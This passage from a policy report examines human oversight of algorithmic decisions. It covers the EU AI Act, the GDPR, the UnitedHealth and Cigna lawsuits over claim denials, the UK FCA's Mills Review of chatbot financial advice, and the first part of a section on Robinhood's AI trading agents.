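The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It imposes extensive duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. The financial uses the Act lists as high-risk are evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Investment advice as such is not listed.

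A system on the list can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. Software that sorts payslips for a loan officer might qualify, but a credit-scoring system cannot, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk under the Act. The judges in the SCHUFA case likewise refused to treat the score as merely preparatory. A tool that summarises loan applications is harder to classify, since leaving out one fact could determine the outcome. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

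Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. But a loan officer can know about automation bias and still approve whatever the software recommends. The article does not require a firm to show that its overseers catch errors.

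Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk system to make a significant decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so a lender could not avoid it by having a person sign off on the decision.

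An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay covers only the chapter containing those duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the high-risk classification, so lawyers could dispute whether it already applies.

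### A risk score on an investment platform

A platform might buy a "risk score" for each customer from a data company and use it to decide who may borrow money to buy shares, who may buy a fund of small-business loans, and how much of each managed portfolio to hold in shares. The table shows how the laws would probably apply if the platform relied strongly on the score.

| Use of the score | Article 22 of the GDPR | UK Act | AI Act |
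|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan to buy shares | Probably applies, as in the SCHUFA case | Safeguards apply unless a human is meaningfully involved | High-risk, because it assesses creditworthiness |
| Refusing access to the fund | Applies only if the refusal is significant enough | Same uncertainty about significance | Not high-risk |
| Setting the portion in shares | May apply, but a contract or consent could permit it | Safeguards apply if the effect is significant | Not high-risk |

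Neither EU judgment explains how serious an effect must be. In CK's case, the judges did not discuss whether losing a €10 phone contract was serious enough. Being refused one fund among many similar ones seems minor, and the refusal may even protect the customer. The allocation could matter more. If a low score reduces the expected return on a €50,000 portfolio from 5% to 4% a year, the customer can expect about €110,000 after 20 years instead of €133,000. But she also takes less risk, so the lower figure does not prove the decision harmed her.

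The exceptions are uncertain too. A client who asks for automated management can explicitly consent to the use of a score. She has a contract with the platform but not with the data company, which might argue that the platform's contract is enough because Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller" without specifying which one. A platform that refuses unsuitable customers might instead say that financial rules require it to screen them. But the exception for decisions authorised by law applies only if a law permits the automated decision and contains safeguards, and a general duty to check suitability may do neither.

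The British test gives platforms an awkward incentive to pay an employee to sign automatic refusals, because they can then claim to be exempt from safeguards they would otherwise have to provide. An employee who signs 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. A court could consider that time, how often she reverses a refusal, and whether she sees anything except the score. The Act sets no minimum time or number of reversals for her involvement to count as meaningful.

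## Health insurance claims: reviewers who approve what the software predicts

US health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but a doctor normally has to make that decision. Lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna allege that software made the judgement instead and that employees merely approved the result. Reporters, Senate investigators and the plaintiffs' lawyers have obtained internal documents about such reviews, so the public record describes the reviewers' targets and working speed in unusual detail.

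### How nH Predict estimates a stay

Many Americans receive Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer keeps more if it pays for less care. Post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital, is one large expense. A stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy, cost traditional Medicare $16,000 on average in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

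nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay. It uses her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in a database of six million, as the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) explains. It then predicts her medical needs, length of stay and discharge date. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020 and which also works for other insurers.

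One of those insurers covered Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer stopped paying, concluding that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

An estimate like this can be accurate on average and still be a bad cut-off. If similar patients' stays are spread evenly around 16.6 days, half of them need longer.

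### How a target turns an estimate into a rule

naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, and 122 doctors called medical directors. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a coordinator can approve further care alone, but only a medical director can deny it. On paper, approval is therefore the easier option.

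Staff targets may have reversed this. The health news site STAT reported that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Employees were under pressure to follow the predictions almost exactly or be fired, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

Suppose a coordinator has 30 patients with a predicted stay of 16.6 days each, or 498 days in total. A 1% margin gives her about five extra days across all of them. If one patient needs another week, she misses the target unless another patient leaves early. She also has to explain the extra week to her manager, but not a discharge on the predicted day. The target makes it much harder for her to disagree with the software's prediction, even though it doesn't change that prediction.

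A strict target also makes the tool look more accurate than it is. If an insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients will leave at about that time, and their stays will seem to confirm the prediction.

UnitedHealth's coordinators decide which cases to send to someone who can deny care. The company argued in court that their performance measures were irrelevant because they cannot deny care themselves. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators.

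### The Lokken case

That order came in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed in November 2023. Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that it did not cover the later services, but it denies the central allegations.

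UnitedHealth says nH Predict helps families and staff plan for a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging care at home. The company says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on the tool when they deny coverage.

Coordinators use the tool to help set the date of a patient's next review, although UnitedHealth says they make the final decision on the date. The prediction could therefore affect coverage even if every medical director ignored it. In Herbert Simon's terms, the tool would influence the "intelligence" phase and not the final choice about coverage. If each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage, a second review raises the risk to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Medicare requires periodic reviews anyway, so some of this risk would exist without nH Predict.

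In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made coverage decisions. The remaining dispute, over whether the company kept that promise, is close to a legal test for decision substitution.

No court has decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. The March 2026 order entitles the plaintiffs to documents showing whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, but not to the tool's source code. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

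### What denials and appeals can prove

UnitedHealth's insurance arm denied 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. Over the same period, its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. These figures come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

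The increase is weak evidence about nH Predict because it concerns admissions, whereas the dispute in Lokken is about how long coverage lasts once a patient is in a facility. A 2022 naviHealth presentation described coordinators using nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient, but UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the tool did not make admission decisions. The company was also testing other software, including a model that increased denials in a 2021 trial. It attributed those additional denials to the model finding evidence that reviewers had missed. The reviews may have become more accurate, or the software may have been better at finding reasons to refuse than reasons to approve.

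The "90% error rate" mentioned in many reports about the Lokken case comes from the complaint. It refers to the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed, not the share of nH Predict's estimates that were wrong. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the reversals are weak evidence about the other denials.

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) provides better data in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. They reversed 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued.

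About 18 of every 100 denials led to an appeal, and 17 to a reversal. Nobody re-examined the other 82, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if all 82 were correct, to 99%, if all were mistaken. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true share below 95%. But some patients with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal or have nobody to help them.

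An appeal may succeed because it corrects the paperwork, even if the reviewer made no mistake. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from paperwork problems, such as incorrect information from doctors. But the inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and a 95% reversal rate is a good reason to examine the first review.

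### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is much simpler than nH Predict. It flags claims in which the diagnosis is not one that Cigna accepts for the test or procedure. Company doctors then sign the denials in batches, according to former employees cited in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023). The tests and treatments on the PxDx list typically cost a few hundred dollars each.

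ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said, "We literally click and submit," and added that it took ten seconds to do 50 claims.

Cigna denies that the algorithm rejected claims without review. It has publicly described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that does not use AI and helps the company pay for common, inexpensive tests faster. Cigna also says that PxDx does not deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment, but the patient may still have to pay the bill.

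There is a reasonable case for automating such decisions, because a doctor may have little to add when a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses. But the insurer could then do so openly, telling patients that software applied a rule and having doctors consider the exceptions. Telling patients matters because someone who believes a doctor has already studied her case has less reason to appeal.

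Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The judge agreed with Cigna that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A patient sees the refusal but not the process behind it, as did OQ, whose lender relied on a SCHUFA score, so she may not know which software handled her claim. The case continues, and *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of three million people. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

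### What a reviewer has time to read

One Cigna medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, according to Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. If he had done nothing else for 21 eight-hour days, he would have had about ten seconds for each claim. The table shows how much someone reading 240 words a minute could read per claim at different review speeds. The last two rows are hypothetical.

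| Pace | Time per case | Words read |
|---|---|---|
| 50 claims in ten seconds | 0.2 seconds | Fewer than 1 |
| Cigna's reported average | 1.2 seconds | About 5 |
| 60,000 claims in a month | 10 seconds | About 40 |
| 40 cases in a day | 12 minutes | About 2,900 |
| 24 cases in a day | 20 minutes | 4,800 |

A 60-page medical file with 300 words a page takes 75 minutes to read in full. A reviewer with 12 minutes can read about ten pages, so whatever chooses those pages has a lot of influence over her decision. UnitedHealth tested software that points reviewers to the most important evidence, and found that it cut the time per request by six to ten minutes. The company told its staff that reviewers still had to verify the evidence.

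Saving time does no harm if reviewers can spend it on difficult cases. But suppose software cuts a 20-minute review to 12 minutes and the firm raises the daily quota from 24 cases to 40. The new quota leaves a reviewer no time to return to the full file when a summary looks odd, so she has to rely on the software even if its designers meant her to check it.

Rewards for speed have a similar effect. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, said the company tracked how long doctors took and used their speed to set raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We’re Reading*.

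### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system over which she had little control fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technological system, and the organisation behind it, from blame. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light suggested that a valve had closed when it was still open, yet the operators took much of the blame.

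A care coordinator with a 1% target is in a similar position. She may miss her target if she keeps a patient past the predicted date, but if she follows the prediction and the patient falls at home, the file will show that she thought he was ready to leave.

The Cigna doctors are a harder case, because a doctor can decline to sign a denial that she has not read. But one doctor could not have reviewed 60,000 claims properly. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 5,000 hours, or a month's work for 30 doctors. The doctor is responsible for accepting that workload and the company for assigning it.

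The plaintiffs in these cases have sued the companies, not the reviewers. The reviewers still protect their employers, since UnitedHealth's main defence is that doctors made the decisions. Ben Green identified this problem in policies that rely on human oversight.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California responded with SB 1120, which since January 2025 has barred software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another competent health professional may decide medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by describing its tool as simple sorting software.

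Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Arizona's, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas forbids using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly".

Doctors at Cigna already signed the denials, so a law requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed little there. California and Arizona specify what the doctor must do, but neither state sets a minimum review time. To check compliance, an inspector would therefore need records of how reviewers worked, as under the British test of "meaningful" human involvement.

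State laws also have limited reach because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage, which is why the Lokken plaintiffs lost most of their claims. Federal rules in force since January 2024 restrict how these plans use algorithms, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. A Medicare memo from February 2024 allows AI to help predict the length of a stay but requires the coverage decision to reflect the individual patient's circumstances. The Senate subcommittee objected that the memo did not explain how insurers should stop the prediction from influencing that decision. It recommended making insurers disclose how they use predictive tools and adopt rules against undue influence on reviewers.

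Medicare has begun testing AI in its own reviews. Traditional Medicare rarely requires approval before treatment, but since January 2026, technology companies have screened requests for certain services in six states under a trial called WISeR. Only a clinician can refuse a request. The companies receive a share of Medicare's savings, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. This gives them a reason to set demanding targets for their reviewers, so requiring a clinician may protect patients less than it seems to.

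### What investment firms have in common with insurers

An investment firm could unintentionally create the same pressure. Suppose it lets advisers depart from a model portfolio, but requires the average share allocation across each adviser's clients to stay within 1 percentage point of the model's. An adviser has 50 clients whose model portfolios are 60% shares. She moves one client, who needs a house deposit in three years, down to 10%. This lowers the average by 1 point (50 points ÷ 50 clients) and uses up her allowance. The next client who needs a house deposit soon must either keep too much in shares or wait until another client takes more risk.

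The contract claim in Lokken could also have an equivalent in finance. A firm that promises clients a personal review by an adviser may breach its contract if a model determines every portfolio.

A Medicare Advantage insurer saves money when it refuses to pay for care, whereas an investment firm usually earns more when clients invest more or choose expensive products. An adviser who approves everything the software suggests is therefore more likely to sell a client something unsuitable than to deny her something she needs.

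A patient knows at once that her insurer has refused to pay and can ask for another review of the same file, but an investor with an unsuitable portfolio receives no such notice and may not complain until prices fall. The advisory firm could ask a second adviser to reassess a random sample of approved recommendations without seeing the model's output. Unlike appeals, the sample would include clients who had not noticed a problem.

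## Ordinary chatbots used as financial advisers: the UK's Mills Review

Someone who asks ChatGPT where to invest £20,000 may get a specific answer and act on it the same evening. If the investment turns out to be unsuitable, she will probably have nobody to claim compensation from, because she has not hired an adviser and the company that runs the chatbot is not a financial firm. Mills investigated this problem for the FCA in the July 2026 review that also set out the autonomy spectrum. In the health insurance cases, patients could argue that a doctor should have read their files. Here the user is the only person who could check the answer, and she may have asked because she did not know enough to decide alone.

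### When an answer counts as advice

The UK regulates financial services by activity. Anyone who gives investment advice as a business needs the FCA's authorisation, whether they are a bank, a technology company or, in Mills' example, a dentist. The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need authorisation from those that don't. The Treasury defines it, and the FCA can recommend changes.

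For most authorised firms, investment advice means a personal recommendation on a specific investment. A firm makes one when it recommends that a client buy, sell or hold a particular product, and either presents the recommendation as suitable for her or bases it on her circumstances. The table shows how this test applies to three answers a chatbot might give an investor who needs her house deposit in three years. The fund is invented.

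| Chatbot's answer | Personal? | Specific investment? | Advice if an authorised firm gave it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An index fund spreads your money across many companies." | No | No | No, this is information |
| "You need the money in three years, so keep 90% in cash and 10% in shares." | Yes | No | Probably not, because it names only types of asset |
| "Put £2,000 into the Northfield Global Index Fund, which suits your plans." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

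A single conversation can produce all three. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, describes a chatbot that explains a product, sets out the options and then, when pressed, says what it would do in the user's position.

Even the third answer does not settle whether the chatbot's provider needs authorisation, because the provider must also be giving advice "by way of business". Hassans consider it an open question whether a developer who has not set out to advise anyone is doing so. The law is stricter in another respect for companies without authorisation. Advising on the merits of buying a particular investment can count as regulated advice even if the company has not tailored it to the client.

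According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, general-purpose chatbots are not regulated, but a tool set up specifically to give financial advice probably would be. Because this distinction depends on the tool's purpose, two tools could give the same investor the same answer with different legal consequences.

The second answer in the table shows a bigger weakness in the test. The law may treat a recommendation about which index fund to choose as advice, but not a recommendation about how to split money between shares and cash, which matters far more. If the investor puts 70% of her £20,000 into shares and share prices fall by 40%, she loses £5,600. With 10% in shares, she loses £800. Choosing between two index funds whose annual charges differ by 0.1 percentage points would change the cost of a £14,000 holding by £14 a year.

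Since April 2026, authorised firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", in which they suggest ready-made options to groups of people in similar circumstances. A firm might suggest an investment fund to customers with large cash balances who don't expect to need the money for years. A chatbot can make more personal suggestions by using everything a person has told it about themselves. Regulated firms complained to Mills that they cannot offer help that personal without taking on the full obligations of an adviser.

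### What people say they do

The research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts in April 2026 for its *AI Consumer Research*, which the FCA commissioned. About 26% considered tools such as ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice. Mills' summary describes these people as trusting the tools for financial advice, but the question also covered information, so the 26% may include people who would trust a chatbot to explain what a pension is but not to choose one.

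The survey's best-known finding is that 20% of participants would use AI that acts on its own within goals they had set. The FCA equated this to 11 million adults. But only 4% said they would definitely use it, while 16% said they probably would and 68% said they probably or definitely would not. Each participant judged one of five hypothetical services, such as an AI that manages insurance or moves money between accounts. For the service that managed savings and investments, 34% would use a version that only made recommendations, 28% one that asked permission before each action and 20% one that acted alone.

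Yonder also asked people who had used AI when looking for a financial product what they did next. Among those looking for investments, 78% said they compared the AI's advice with other information, and 18% said they followed its suggestion. They could choose more than one answer, so some may have done both. If these reports are accurate, most of these investors used the chatbot as decision support.

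A more worrying group is regular AI users who trust AI not to mislead them or to admit when it does not know something. In this group, 51% would use the AI that acts alone, compared with 21% of more critical users. They were also more likely to overestimate their protection, with 39% believing they could complain through a formal route if a chatbot's investment advice went wrong, compared with 18% of more critical users.

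The FCA found similar misunderstandings on 24 July 2026, when it surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. It reported that 44% mistakenly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI. The 44% figure is hard to interpret because an authorised firm's AI tool can be subject to regulation, so participants who had such a tool in mind were not entirely wrong.

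The second figure seems to contradict the finding that 86% understood the need to check the sources an AI cites. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 24% of participants (38 + 86 − 100) held both views. Some may have meant that relying on AI alone is fine once they have checked its sources. Others may have agreed with both statements because each sounded reasonable.

Neither survey measured decision substitution, because neither tested whether a different recommendation would have changed what people did. Stated trust is a poor guide to this, as the Canadian experiment showed. People may also overstate how carefully they check advice, since checking it sounds more responsible than simply following it.

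Interest in a hypothetical service also does not reliably predict its use. In the French workplace savings plans, only a small minority of the employees who started signing up for the robo-adviser subscribed. Stated interest could also understate eventual use, because people who dislike the idea of an AI managing their money may change their minds after a few months of good recommendations.

There is some evidence of harm, though it doesn't show how common the problem is. Debt advisers told Mills about clients who had first got incorrect information from a chatbot. The advisers then had to guide them back to safer choices, which can be difficult because misinformation may keep influencing people after it is corrected.

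### How the rules place responsibility on firms

When an authorised firm uses AI, two sets of rules make it hard for the firm to blame the software. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must design products to meet customers' needs, provide fair value, help customers make informed decisions and support them afterwards. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for particular parts of the business. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the areas it covers.

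Suppose an investment platform's assistant, built on another company's language model, recommends 70% in shares to the investor who needs her deposit in three years. Under the Consumer Duty, the platform should check whether customers with short deadlines end up with too much risk. If it never checked, the senior manager responsible for the service would have to explain why that was reasonable, and could not simply blame the model's developer.

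This arrangement avoids part of the problem at naviHealth, where the care coordinators had little power over the targets that pushed them to follow the software's predictions. A senior manager can change a target, hire more reviewers or withdraw the tool, and being accountable gives her a reason to do so before something goes wrong.

The Mills Review found that the Senior Managers Regime works well up to level 3 of the autonomy spectrum, where AI recommends and a human decides. The regime becomes more complicated to apply at level 4, where a human approves the AI's actions, and much harder to apply at level 5, where a human only monitors them. A manager may struggle to show that she had meaningful control over a system that made thousands of small decisions. Under the Consumer Duty, one-off consent may also be insufficient for a system that acts continuously.

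Most firms appear to be below that point. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire in a Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. As at the insurers, though, a person's formal role does not show how much she contributes to the decision.

Neither set of rules covers a company outside the regulatory perimeter. If the investor gets the same 70% recommendation from the same model through a general-purpose chatbot, no senior manager answers to the FCA for it. She also cannot take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes between consumers and financial firms. General consumer law might help her, but Mills cites the Law Commission's view that its effectiveness depends on the context.

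### What Mills recommended

Mills made seven main recommendations to the FCA's board. On the regulatory perimeter, he proposed a further review of general-purpose chatbots, to finish within three to six months, by early January 2027 at the latest. It would examine how people use chatbots for investments, pensions, mortgages and other financial decisions, and how the legal tests for advice apply to a continuous conversation. The FCA could then rewrite its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or make no change.

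The issue is urgent partly because chatbot companies' business models are changing. They may start charging financial firms for referrals or for a more prominent place in answers. This matters because people in the Bayreuth experiment could not tell when a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund. Mills worries that such arrangements will become established outside the regulatory perimeter before regulators adapt.

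Mills also wants the FCA to prepare less drastic measures than full authorisation. Under the Designated Activities Regime, the authorities can set rules for an activity without requiring everyone who carries it out to become an authorised firm. For example, although he does not propose this, they might require a chatbot to ask when a user needs her money before it suggests how much to put into shares. That rule would address the second answer in the table.

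As firms adopt more autonomous systems, Mills wants the FCA to explain what counts as reasonable steps and good outcomes. Firms should keep testing systems after launch and be able to show that their controls work. Checking whether human reviewers catch planted errors would provide better evidence of this than a log of their approvals.

For AI agents, Mills recommended a common framework that would establish whom an agent represents, what it may do and who is liable if it makes a mistake. The customer would give the agent a mandate with clear limits and could withdraw that mandate. For example, an investor might let an agent put up to £200 a month into index funds but forbid it to use the savings for her house deposit. Mills preferred to develop the standards as part of Open Finance, a programme for sharing customers' financial data securely, although he acknowledged that AI may spread faster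 than the programme develops.

A mandate of this kind would make delegation more open, because the investor would have to say what she was delegating. But the agent might also draft the mandate. If she accepts its suggested limits without considering them, the agent has set the limits of its own authority, much as a robo-adviser's default can determine how much risk a client takes.

Mills' last recommendation was for a free, public-interest AI service for financial information and guidance. Without one, he argued, the best help might go to people who can pay for the most capable models, or come from companies with products to sell. The FCA would develop the idea with partners such as the government-backed Money and Pensions Service. A public service would have no commercial reason to favour one fund over another, but it could still displace its users' judgement. If it were widely used, a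 mistake would affect many people at once.

### The FCA's response

Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that the FCA was not yet asking for new powers over AI. Legal 500 reports that he thought the regulatory perimeter might eventually have to change, but saw this as a question for society and Parliament.

Six days later, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said its answer was to "make the existing boundary clearer" rather than simply expand its remit, according to COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*. The FCA was already working on six of Mills' seven recommendations. It chose to build on existing projects instead of creating the public-interest service, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) explains.

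The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on the same day. One firm had set up an independent ethics panel to examine proposed uses of AI before launch, while others had added governance only afterwards. The document creates no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

The FCA asked AI providers to add clear and consistent disclaimers to chatbots outside the perimeter, but their usefulness will depend on the wording. In the FCA's July survey, 73% of young investors already knew that AI can be inaccurate, so most of them would learn nothing new from another warning that "AI can make mistakes". Only 40% of Yonder's participants correctly recognised the lack of recourse. A warning about that might persuade some users to check an answer or go to an authorised firm, but it would not help them judge whether 70% in shares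 was too much.

On 24 November, the FCA warned technology companies whose agents act for consumers that they cannot avoid regulation by calling themselves technology providers if their products include regulated services. The FCA did not name any company. Its statement came shortly after Meta announced the UK launch of Muse, a personal agent that Meta says can renew car insurance and chase refunds, according to CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says*.

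Those services may include payments, credit broking and financial advice. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that authorised firms and their senior managers remain responsible for AI they buy from others. Firms should also prepare for customers who use AI agents to deal with them, including by checking what each customer has allowed the agent to do. The FCA said it would use its powers against companies that offered regulated services without authorisation.

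This statement is firmer than the October speech, but it mainly concerns agents that move money, borrow or invest for their users. A chatbot that tells someone how to divide her savings but leaves her to place the trades can determine the same investment decision and is less likely to need authorisation.

### Whether to clarify the boundary or move it

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do. The FCA responded in March by promising examples of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*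 (2026). The October document included these examples, but they are for authorised firms and do little for someone using a chatbot outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter.

The FCA argues for patience mainly because detailed rules would soon be out of date, whereas broad duties can apply to any technology. "Legislation will never keep up," Rathi said in June, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026). He compared AI with "buy now, pay later" lending, which took about six years to come under regulation. The comparison also supports the committee's complaint, because customers spent those years without the protection of regulation.

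Many chatbot users have no adviser to go back to, which is a stronger argument for caution. Only 9% of UK adults receive regulated financial advice in a year. Among adults with at least £10,000 they could invest, 61% keep three-quarters or more of it in cash. Some have good reasons, such as a house purchase, but others may never have compared their options.

A chatbot can help such people without recommending a specific investment. If it prompts a saver to move £20,000 from an account paying 1% to one paying 4%, she gains £600 a year before tax. Mills reports that UK households hold about £300 billion in low-interest accounts, on which each extra percentage point of interest would earn savers £3 billion a year. Not all of that would be a gain to the economy, because much of it would come from banks' profits, and banks that lost cheap deposits might lend less.

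The law firm Hassans argues that bringing every general-purpose model within the regulatory perimeter would be unworkable and would probably lead chatbots to refuse questions about money. A refusal protects an investor from a bad portfolio, but it also leaves a saver in an account that pays 1%. Hassans also rejects leaving the rules unchanged, and asks whether regulators could grant permission for a narrow range of products or customers and widen it as evidence accumulates.

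The FCA therefore has a good case against requiring authorisation for every chatbot that discusses money, but this does not justify relying only on a clearer explanation of what counts as investment advice. That would help companies decide whether they need authorisation, but it would not protect a user who receives the second answer in the table, which would probably still not count as investment advice. Limited rules on what chatbots must ask and disclose could cover that answer without banning it.

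### Hong Kong and the European Union

Hong Kong's securities regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, took a more specific approach in a circular to licensed firms on 12 November 2024. It classed the use of generative AI for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. Firms must have a human review the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. They must also test whether small changes in the wording of a question alter the answer, and tell clients they are dealing with AI. Mills' comparison of national approaches in July 2026 still describes Hong Kong's regulators as using guidance within existing rules.

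Mandatory review would prevent a licensed firm from letting a chatbot recommend investments unchecked, but it would be expensive. At three minutes each, 10,000 recommendations a day would take 500 hours, or the full working day of about 63 people. A firm that hired ten would have to choose between long waits and reviews of less than 30 seconds, which would encourage the rubber-stamping alleged in the lawsuit against Cigna.

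Factual accuracy is also only part of what makes advice good. A reviewer could confirm a fund's charges and past returns without noticing that the client needs her money in three years. Hong Kong firms have a separate duty to ensure that their recommendations are suitable, so someone has to check that too.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial regulation across the EU, issued a statement on AI in retail investment services on 30 May 2024. It reminded firms that they must act in clients' best interests whatever tools they use, and that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI make them. It did not require a person to check every recommendation.

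ESMA also warned firms about staff who use public chatbots such as ChatGPT, with or without their managers' knowledge. An EU firm is responsible for a portfolio that its adviser copies from a chatbot into a report. But ESMA's statement and Hong Kong's circular are both addressed to investment firms, so neither applies when a client asks the same chatbot at home.

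## Trading agents: Robinhood customers who let AI place the orders

Someone who asks a chatbot where to invest still has to place the order herself. Since May 2026, customers of the US broker Robinhood have been able to let an AI agent both choose investments and place the orders. The agent can buy shares while the customer is asleep, including shares she has never heard of, and Robinhood's terms still treat the purchase as her decision.

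### How a customer connects an agent

Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May. The customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems operate other companies' software, then opens and funds a separate account. The agent can trade only in that account, but Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that the agent can read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

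The customer gets a notification whenever the agent trades, and can disconnect the agent with one tap. On the same day, Robinhood launched a credit card for agents, with an option to approve every purchase. For share trades, it promised only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate".

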